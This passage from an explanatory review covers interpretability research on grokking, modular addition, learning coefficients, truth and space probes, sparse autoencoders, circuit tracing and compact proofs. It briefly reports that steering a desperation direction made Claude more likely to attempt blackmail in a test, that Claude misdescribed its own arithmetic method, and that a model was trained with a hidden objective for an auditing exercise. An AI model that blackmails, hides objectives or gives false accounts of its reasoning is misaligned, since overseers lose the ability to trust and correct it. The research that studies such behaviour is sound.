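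Both kinds of network answer every question correctly, so testing their answers alone cannot distinguish them. Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of deeper ones. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

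### One algorithm or two

This was bad news for anyone hoping to interpret large models, because if tiny networks learn different algorithms from the same data, interpreting one network may teach us little about another. Two 2025 papers with many of the same authors argue that the difference was mostly in how people had described the networks.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the input to a first-layer neuron is close to $\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\psi)$. If $\phi=\psi$ in every neuron, the neurons together receive only the sum of the two points on the circle, and the possible sums form a disc, as in the pizza. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons receive both points separately, and the possible combinations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In hundreds of networks, transformers gave mostly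 discs, whether their attention was constant or ordinary. A network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock also gave mostly discs. Only a design that passes the two numbers on side by side, without adding them, gave a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock as originally described is possible but doesn't arise in practice.

The revised account keeps much of the earlier one, including the circles, the small number of frequencies and the final comparison of angles. It changes the middle of the calculation, where attention was thought to multiply the two inputs and pass on a finished angle. The mathematical argument assumes neurons of the simple form above, and the detailed comparison of their phases covers networks with one hidden layer.

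*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the method all these networks share as an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In its exact form, the theorem lets us find 8 + 7 on the 12-hour dial from two easier sums. Dividing 15 by 3 leaves 0, so the answer is 0, 3, 6 or 9. Dividing 15 by 4 leaves 3, so it is 3, 7 or 11. Only 3 is on both lists. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split this way, but each frequency still favours a group of answers, and the right answer is the only one in every group.

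They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks $m$ of them at random for modulus $n$, then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of the highest possible score, provided that

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For a 90% chance of a 10% margin, this gives six frequencies for modulus 113 and only 13 for a modulus of one million.

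Researchers in 2026 have concentrated on how training finds such solutions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 neurons on modulus 23 and found that each neuron ended up with one frequency. Most of their proofs concern neurons that square their input. The square of $\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi)$ contains the term $\cos(w(a+b)+2\phi)$. The neuron multiplies this by an output weight that varies with the answer $c$ as $\cos(wc+2\phi)$, with the phase doubled to match. If many neurons have phases spread evenly round the circle, these products average to $\tfrac12\cos w(a+b-c)$, the same score as in the clock. The remaining unwanted terms give the answers $2a$ and $2b$ half the score of the right one. With modulus 23 and all frequencies in use, the next-highest scores after the correct answer to 8 + 7, which is 15, therefore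 belong to 14 and 16.

He and colleagues also prove that the frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the winner depends on the random starting weights. A frequency grows fastest if it starts strong and its input and output phases are already nearly aligned. In their account of grokking, the network first memorises, then goes through two stages in which weight decay helps it generalise, which largely confirms the outline from 2023. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) also attributes the learning of features to weight decay. Researchers have studied networks that add two small numbers for four years, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) argues that they have not fully explained why the training data lead gradient descent to these waves.

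### An effective theory of grokking

The explanations so far describe individual weights and neurons. An effective theory instead uses only the few variables that matter at the chosen scale, as the gas laws do.

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) built a theory of a network that learns ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. The network turns each number $k$ into an embedding $E_k$ (a list of adjustable numbers), adds the two embeddings, and passes the sum to a decoder, which gives the answer. The theory describes only the embeddings.

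Suppose the network has learned that 6 + 8 = 14. If $E_5+E_9=E_6+E_8$, the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9, so the network gets that right without ever having seen it. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues assumed that training acts on the embeddings as if it were reducing

$$\ell_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{Z}\,\operatorname{mean}\,|E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n|^2,\qquad Z=\sum_k|E_k|^2$$

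where the mean covers all pairs of training examples with $i+j=m+n$. Dividing by $Z$ means that shrinking all the embeddings together gains nothing.

At the minimum, each such pair of examples gives one equation between embeddings. Too few examples leave many arrangements possible, but with enough of them the only solution spaces the numbers evenly along a straight line, and the network can generalise. The theory predicted this would happen once the training data included about 40% of all the sums. Liu and colleagues then trained real networks, measured what share of the possible parallelograms their embeddings formed, and found that the change also came at about 40%.

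The theory also predicted that training would take longer the closer the data were to this threshold, because the last departures from the straight line would disappear more slowly. Real networks showed the same trend, but the numbers differed from the predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that they differed because the theory leaves out the decoder.

They also varied the learning rates and weight decay and recorded which of four phases each network ended up in, counting 90% accuracy within 100,000 steps as success.

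| Phase | Training examples | Unseen examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Learned | Learned less than 1,000 steps later |
| Grokking | Learned | Learned after a longer delay |
| Memorisation | Learned | Not learned |
| Confusion | Not learned | Not learned |

On Liu and colleagues' maps, grokking lies between comprehension and memorisation. It occurs when the decoder learns to memorise faster than the embeddings become orderly. They therefore regard it as a symptom of badly chosen settings. In a transformer, dropout, a standard technique that switches off random neurons during training, entirely removed the delay in generalisation. They also produced grokking on purpose in a network that recognises handwritten digits. So the delay is partly an artefact of how people train these networks, but the link between orderly embeddings and generalisation doesn't depend on the delay.

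### Smooth curves from sudden jumps

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer one explanation for both. They assume that knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, called quanta, which a network either has or lacks, and that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first.

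Suppose each prediction needs one quantum, and the share of predictions that need the $k$-th most common one follows a power law. The avoidable loss after learning the first $n$ is then proportional to the share that needs the rest:

$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L(n)\propto\sum_{k>n}p_k\propto n^{-\alpha}$$

For $\alpha=1$, a network that has learned 10 quanta lacks those required for 5.8% of predictions, and one that has learned 100 lacks those required for 0.6%. Networks learn each quantum abruptly, but with thousands of them the overall fall in loss looks smooth. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the avoidable loss of a network with $N$ parameters is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. Rarer quanta need proportionally more training steps, so the avoidable loss after $S$ steps is proportional to $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha=1$, doubling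 the parameters halves the avoidable loss, but halving it through longer training takes four times as many steps.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted curves on toy datasets. For language models, they used gradients to group predictions that seemed to draw on the same skill. The frequencies of these groups roughly followed a power law with an exponent that fits the measured loss curves. The researchers call this finding tentative, and it depends on whether the groups are real skills.

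*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of parameters well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model that matches published results better. In this model the loss falls equally fast with parameters and with steps, as would be expected if skills were learned one after another, each in about the same time. But if frequencies fall only as $1/k$, both models wrongly predict that larger networks do no better, and the paper offers a third model for that case.

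None of these laws would reveal a dangerous skill that matters for only one prediction in a billion, because the skill has almost no effect on the average loss.

### Singular learning theory

Grokking networks move from a solution with a large total weight to a simpler one. Both solutions have the same number of parameters, so counting parameters can't show which is simpler. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded on algebraic geometry, provides a better measure. The mathematician Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of the research organisation Timaeus, are among those who have brought the theory to AI safety.

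The idea is to ask how much room there is around a solution. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than $\varepsilon$ above the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and $m$ is a whole number that matters much less. With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$, the second weight is free to vary, so the region is a strip of width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution. In ordinary statistical models $\lambda$ is always half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be far lower, because many changes to the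 weights make no difference.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a way to estimate it for real networks. The researcher shakes the trained weights $w^*$ at random, with a pull that keeps them close by, and measures the average rise in loss:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\ell_n$ is the loss on them, and $1/(n\beta)$ acts as a temperature. Physicists will recognise the equipartition theorem, in which each direction with a quadratic energy has an average energy of half the temperature. So a direction in which the loss rises as $w^2$ adds ½ to the estimate. One in which it rises as $w^4$ adds ¼, and a flat direction adds nothing.

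Watanabe's free energy formula shows why a learner might move suddenly from one solution to another. With $n$ examples, a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

$$n\,\ell_n(w^*)+\lambda\ln n$$

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.30 and $\lambda=10$, and a complex one has a loss of 0.29 and $\lambda=60$. The simple solution is favored until there are about 55,000 examples, after which the complex one is favored.

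Gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule, so real training may not work this way. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), by Hoogland, Murfet and others, therefore tracked the coefficient through the training of a small language model and of transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. It used changes in the coefficient to divide training into stages, then compared the stages with what the networks could do. In the language model, the stages matched a progression from predicting common pairs of tokens to predicting longer phrases, and then to forming attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applied a version of the coefficient to single attention heads to track how they specialise.

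The coefficient can show that something inside a network has changed even when the loss hardly moves, but researchers still need to look at the mechanism to find out what the network has learned. The estimates are also hard to check against exact values. Researchers are still working out upper bounds for very simple networks, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an earlier formula is sometimes far from the known values.

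### Renormalisation

Renormalisation is the physicist's method for finding out which details of a system matter on a large scale. One averages over the smallest parts, describes what remains with a model of the same form but new numbers, and repeats. Take a chain of tiny magnets that each point up or down, and let $K$ measure how strongly neighbours align. Averaging over every second magnet leaves another such chain, with a new strength $K'$ given by

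$$\tanh K'=\tanh^2 K$$

Starting from $K=1$, the strength falls to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. Any other finite starting value also shrinks towards zero, so magnets that are far apart are practically independent.

A neural network has no obvious equivalent of neighbouring magnets, so it is unclear what to average over. A 2022 textbook by the physicists Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida and the mathematician Boris Hanin treats each layer as one step of renormalisation and follows how the statistics of the activations change with depth. This helps engineers choose starting weights that keep signals from exploding or dying out in a deep network. It is much less useful for identifying the algorithm a trained network uses, so renormalisation has so far contributed less to interpretability than the study of grokking has.

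Physicists have also begun to organise this research on a larger scale. Surya Ganguli directs the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, which started in 2025 and also includes computer scientists, mathematicians and neuroscientists.

### From small networks to large ones

Results about toy networks may not carry over to larger ones. Mathematicians already knew a neat solution to modular addition, but nobody knows whether most of what a language model does has one. Larger networks also have more room to memorise. *Too Big to Think* (2025) trained a transformer with 10.63 million parameters on addition and subtraction for 1.5 million steps. The model scored about 98% on the kinds of examples it had trained on, but 0% on examples that combined 5 and 7, which were left out of the training data. This preliminary check of one model shows that long training doesn't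 always lead to grokking, but it doesn't show that large models can't grok. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats the effect of size as a competition between the time a model takes to memorise and the time it takes to generalise.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), however, reports signs of grokking in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They appear at different times for different groups of training data, so the overall loss shows no jump. This result and the skill frequencies that Michaud and colleagues estimated both fit the idea that a smooth loss curve is made of many small transitions. But these results concern the course of training, and models with similar loss curves can use different algorithms.

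Proving a network safe requires knowing the mechanism in that particular network. For modular addition, researchers can write down the mechanism in a few lines and test it on every possible input. A language model has far more mechanisms, for much harder tasks, and too many possible inputs to test. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to find a single mechanism, and expected larger models to require automated methods.

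## What physicists find inside language models

Before researchers can explain how a language model calculates something, they must find out which properties of a text the model represents. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) links this search to guaranteed safe AI, because people need to know which variables a model computes with to turn it into a formally verifiable program. Tegmark's group at MIT has done much of this work, using probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions.

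### How to look for a feature

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list $x$ of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a formula $w\cdot x+b$ that a researcher fits to labelled examples. For example, it might be fitted to give a high number for French text and a low one for other text. If the probe also works on new examples, the activations contain information about whether the text is French, but the model may not use it.

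A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, because it learns its own dictionary of features. In the standard version, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) sets out, an encoder turns the activations into feature strengths $f$, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation $\hat x$ of the activations:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

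Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert f\rVert_0$ is the number of features with a strength other than zero. (Engineers use a smoother penalty in practice, because a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow.) The dictionary can contain far more features than there are activations. Researchers think models do much the same, packing many features into slightly overlapping directions and using only a few at a time.

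Suppose there are two activations and three features, whose directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are 120 degrees apart, with $d_1=(1,0)$. The activations (2, 0) equal both $2d_1$ and $3d_1+d_2+d_3$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the one-feature description has a loss of 0.1 and the three-feature description has a loss of 0.3, so training favours the simpler one. If the activations are instead $2d_1+0.2d_2$, using both features gives a loss of 0.2, while using $d_1$ alone, with a strength of 1.9, gives a loss of 0.13. Training therefore favours leaving out the weak feature, even though it is present.

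Interventions test whether a model uses what a researcher has found. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "36 + 59 =" and "21 + 59 =", copies some activations from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves towards 95. If it moves, those activations affect the answer, at least on these prompts, but the researcher may still be wrong about what they represent.

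### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in the activations of three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They replaced some of a model's activations for this statement with those for the same statement about Toronto, which is true. Activations at the end of the sentence were among those that strongly affected whether the model labeled the statement true or false.

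A probe that seems to detect truth may only detect likely text. Marks and Tegmark therefore included negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the sentence false. For negated statements about cities, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63, compared with 0.85 for statements without "not". Probes they trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets.

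Their preferred probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, $\theta=\mu_+-\mu_-$. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate at judging whether a Spanish word had been translated correctly. The two tasks seem to have little in common apart from truth or something close to it.

Marks and Tegmark then added $\theta$ to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. They scored the result on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled the false statements true as confidently as it did real truths. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of averages from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe, scored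 only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the statements about equally well. So two probes with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much their directions affect the model.

However, the direction given by the difference of averages between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test, even though it was a poor guide to truth. An intervention can therefore change the answer for reasons unrelated to the researcher's label. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from what is commonly believed, because they used only uncontroversial statements. If a specification forbids advice that a chatbot believes is harmful, a probe that tracks popular opinion would miss harms that most people don't know about.

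*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why language models have directions that separate true statements from false ones. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model can predict later text better if it can tell true from false. A one-layer transformer trained on data of this kind quickly memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a line.

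### Maps of space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave LLaMA-2 models the names of almost 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variation in the positions of places they had not trained on. Similar probes explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died, but only 36% of the variation in the positions of places in New York City, many of them obscure. More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

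The map might come from the probe instead of the model. If the model only represents which country a place is in, a probe trained on coordinates can assign each country its average latitude and longitude, and the result will look like a map. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time during training. For each place, they calculated the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. This share rose from 7% to 16% when the place's country was left out, still far below the 50% expected by chance. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents geography itself.

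They also found single neurons whose activity tracks location or date. Fixing one such neuron in the smallest LLaMA-2 model at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous work appeared. This shows that the model uses at least some of what the probes detect. But guaranteed safe AI needs a world model that predicts what happens after an action, which a map alone can't do.

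### Circles for days and months

These features are straight lines or pairs of them, and many researchers had assumed all features were like this. Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A feature made of latitude and longitude might split into two independent parts. A circle can't be split this way, because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical position. At the far right of the circle, for example, the height has to be zero.

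They looked for such features by grouping the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder that pointed in similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and examining the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, an early language model, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

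Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the same circles but got 8 and 10 right, about as many as by guessing. It evidently represents the order of the days but can't calculate with it.

In Mistral and Llama, the researchers then moved the day's point on the circle to another day's position and replaced all the other activations for that token with their averages. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying every activation from a prompt with the other day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. The point's two coordinates were almost enough to control the answer, which is much stronger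 evidence than a probe gives.

Researchers still disagree about what the circle represents. In Mistral, the phrase "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday, as expected if the circle represented continuous time. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026) challenges the ring interpretation, using thousands of prompts about uncertain days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", to examine the space between weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable shapes among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, and couldn't tell whether their method had missed some or few existed.

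### Addition on a helix

With features like these, researchers can try to explain a whole calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 possible sums correctly. All three represent a number $a$ approximately as a combination of nine quantities, namely $a$ itself and

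$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,5,10,100$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix, because it goes round several circles while moving along a line. The circle with $T=2$ distinguishes odd from even numbers, and the one with $T=10$ gives the last digit. For 36 + 59, the last digits 6 and 9 are at 216 and 324 degrees on the $T=10$ circle. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of 5. On the $T=100$ circle, 36 and 59 are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The number 195 has the same position on that circle, but a different one along the line.

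In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for $a$ with the nearest point on the fitted helix. At the layer where this worked best, it raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying all the original activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The model could still answer 80% of the prompts when the researchers kept about 1% of the neurons and replaced the activity of the rest with averages. (All their patching experiments used only sums that the model could already do.)

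But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the model turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into a helix for $a+b$. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities of the clock algorithm. Later work on modular addition revised the explanation of this step in small networks, so it is risky to infer from those networks how language models do it. Kantamneni and Tegmark also say that the models may combine the clock with other methods, and the evidence for a helix of the sum is weaker in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. An earlier paper argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, and these results don't rule that out for the unexplained step.

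### Tracking a hidden state

Researchers would do better to know in advance which shapes to look for. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) derives those shapes from the training data. The team, which includes Riechers of Simplex, uses computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

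Suppose a process with hidden states produces the tokens. Someone who knows the rules of the process still has to work out which state it is in, and everything the past tokens reveal about this fits into a belief, meaning a probability for each state. Let the row vector $\eta$ be the current belief. Let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry $(i,j)$ is the probability that the process, starting in state $i$, produces token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After token $x$, the belief becomes

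$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Take a process with two states, A and B. It produces a 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.1 in state B, and otherwise a 0. After each token, it switches to the other state with probability 0.2. If $p$ is the probability of state A, then after a 1 it becomes

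$$p'=\frac{0.9\times0.8\,p+0.1\times0.2\,(1-p)}{0.9\,p+0.1\,(1-p)}$$

If $p$ starts at 0.5, a 1 raises it to 0.74. A second 1 raises it only to 0.78, because the state may have switched in the meantime. A 0 in place of the second 1 would lower it to 0.34. After the first token, $p$ is never between 0.38 and 0.62, and as more tokens arrive, smaller gaps appear in the ranges that remain. The possible values of $p$ form a fractal, a pattern with detail at every scale.

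With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the fractal can be intricate. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a three-state process called Mess3, recorded 64 activations at its last layer, and used linear regression to find a map from activations to beliefs. The mapped points closely reproduced the predicted fractal. The match improved during training, and it held up when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

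In Mess3, the distances between beliefs are closely related to those between next-token predictions, so the transformer might have learned only the predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only when the first two differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but predicting the third requires remembering the first. The theory gives 36 distinct beliefs for this process, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between these beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations, compared with 31% for distances between next-token predictions. This geometry appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers.

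This is the closest interpretability has come to the way physics usually works, because the theory predicted a complicated shape before anyone looked inside the network. But the linear map is a probe, so it doesn't show that the transformer computes its predictions from the beliefs. Predicting the shape also required knowing the hidden process, which Shai and colleagues had written themselves, and nobody can write down the process that produces English text.

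### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Without such a theory, many researchers have relied on sparse autoencoders to find the right features. Li and colleagues examined how these features are arranged in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They looked for parallelograms in which the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". Their first search found mostly noise. The parallelograms became clear in the model's activations only after they removed irrelevant directions, such as one for word length. On a larger scale, features that are active in the same passages tend to point in similar directions. For example, features for code and mathematics form a cluster, which Li and colleagues compare to a lobe of the brain.

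Li and colleagues also measured how unevenly the features spread out in different directions. The widths fall off as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers. This pattern is much weaker in the model's own activations, so it is hard to tell which patterns belong to the model and which come from the autoencoder. They don't explain why any of the structure forms.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse-autoencoder features help with a practical task. The co-authors included Tegmark and Nanda, who had good reason to want the method to work. The team collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no property to detect, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each dataset, they chose the best of five ordinary kinds of probe on one part of the data and tested it on another. They then repeated the process with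 probes on sparse-autoencoder features added to the choices.

With plenty of data, the added probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected the features to help most under difficult conditions, since a few meaningful features should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw activations. They tried as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of yes and no examples, and wrong labels for up to half of the examples. On average, the features gave no meaningful improvement in any of these cases. The features also did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, for example when it was in another language.

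One dataset tested whether a probe could detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The autoencoder had a feature for mentions of living rooms, but the eight features that best separated the training examples also included one for materials used in scientific experiments. A probe that uses clearly named features can therefore still rely on irrelevant ones. The features did help reveal mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simpler methods gave similar results.

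The study tests sparse autoencoders on concepts the researcher has already labelled, which is where their advantage is smallest. The autoencoders may be more useful for finding something nobody has thought to label. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged other teams to find it. One team found it quickly by looking at which features were active when the model described potentially worrying behaviour, and then at training examples that activated the same features. This is good evidence that sparse autoencoders can help with diagnosis, though the experiment involved only one planted objective.

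What the autoencoder leaves out matters more for a guarantee. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear formula can predict about half of the difference $x-\hat x$ from the activations, so the difference is not just random noise. It also reports that larger autoencoders do poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. A larger dictionary may therefore not be enough. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) lists other problems researchers have found, including features that don't have the expected effect on the output and features that split into narrower ones. If the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, it is hard to claim that the features are the variables of the model's program.

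In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than probes on sparse-autoencoder features did, and it made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December it announced a move to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing a problem that matters for safety, measuring progress on a concrete task and trying the simplest method first. Complete reverse engineering was no longer the team's main goal. The new approach is a sensible way to improve diagnosis, but Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to extract verified code depends on complete reverse engineering.

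### Tracing circuits, and how much remains

Anthropic continued with the more ambitious approach and in March 2025 published a method called circuit tracing. The method trains a dictionary to imitate what a model's layers compute, not only to rewrite their activations. Researchers can then draw a graph of how features influence one another on a particular prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento.

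For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that found its last digit. This fits the line and the $T=10$ dial that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models. But when asked how it did the sum, Claude described carrying the one. So a model's account of its method can be wrong, which is a problem for any plan to have a model introspect and write down what it has learned.

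Anthropic's researchers said that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those prompts, the graphs left part of the calculation unexplained. The method also treated the amount of attention between tokens as fixed, so the graphs didn't show why the model moved information from one place to another. In 2026 the company reported finding directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that strengthening the one for desperation made the model more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. Such findings can help developers locate and reduce a dangerous tendency, but they don't explain the rest of the model.

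Researchers have no agreed figure for how much of a frontier model they can explain. One of the few estimates for a large model comes from OpenAI, which in 2024 trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even this result overstates how much researchers understood, because the features still needed interpreting and the autoencoder covered only one point in the network, not the calculations before and after it.

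A proof would also have to show that whatever these explanations leave out has a limited effect, even on prompts nobody has tried. A sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee this, because it is trained to keep its average error small and can still drop weak or rare features.

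## Using an interpretation to shorten a proof

Someone who knows how a network works may be able to sort its inputs into groups that the network treats alike, and then prove something about each group instead of each input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a network small enough that they could compare every proof with the exact answer.

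Their theorems put a lower bound on the network's accuracy, the share of all possible inputs that it gets right. Each proof combines a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy, whatever the weights, with a record of that calculation for this network's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record. A calculation that always returns 0 is very short but proves nothing useful. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but makes the longest proof. A compact proof lies between these extremes, and the question is how much accuracy it can still guarantee.

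### A network that finds the largest number

The network receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It is a transformer with one attention layer, one attention head and no ReLU neurons. Gross and colleagues trained it 151 times from different random weights, and the trained networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. They worked out the algorithm on one of these networks, then confirmed it on the rest.

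The network scores every possible answer using three parts of its weights. The first part sets the attention. It hardly depends on the last number in the input (the one that does the attending), and it favours larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. The second part copies the attended numbers into the scores, so attending fully to 50 puts the answer 50 about 21.7 points ahead of a typical other answer. The third part, the direct path, lets the last number affect the scores without going through attention, but its contributions average only about 2.5 points in size.

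With the input 12, 50, 49, 30, the network puts about 77% of its attention on 50 and 22% on 49, so 50 leads by roughly 12 points. With 49, 50, 49, 49, the shares are 53% for 50 and 47% for the three 49s together. The lead shrinks to 1.5 points, which the direct path could overturn. The interpretation is therefore also useful for deciding where to look for mistakes. Copying works poorly for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

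### Fewer cases to check

There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and checking them all takes about $2^{47}$ operations. The first saving comes from the way attention adds things up. Fix the largest number, the last number and some wrong answer, and call the two remaining numbers $a$ and $b$. Ignoring the small effect of their order, the right answer beats the wrong one if

$$F(a,b)=C+g(a)+g(b)>0$$

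where $C$ depends only on what we have fixed, and $g(a)$ is the attention weight of $a$ times the amount by which it favours the right answer. (Dividing by the total weight, as attention does, cannot change the sign.) It follows that

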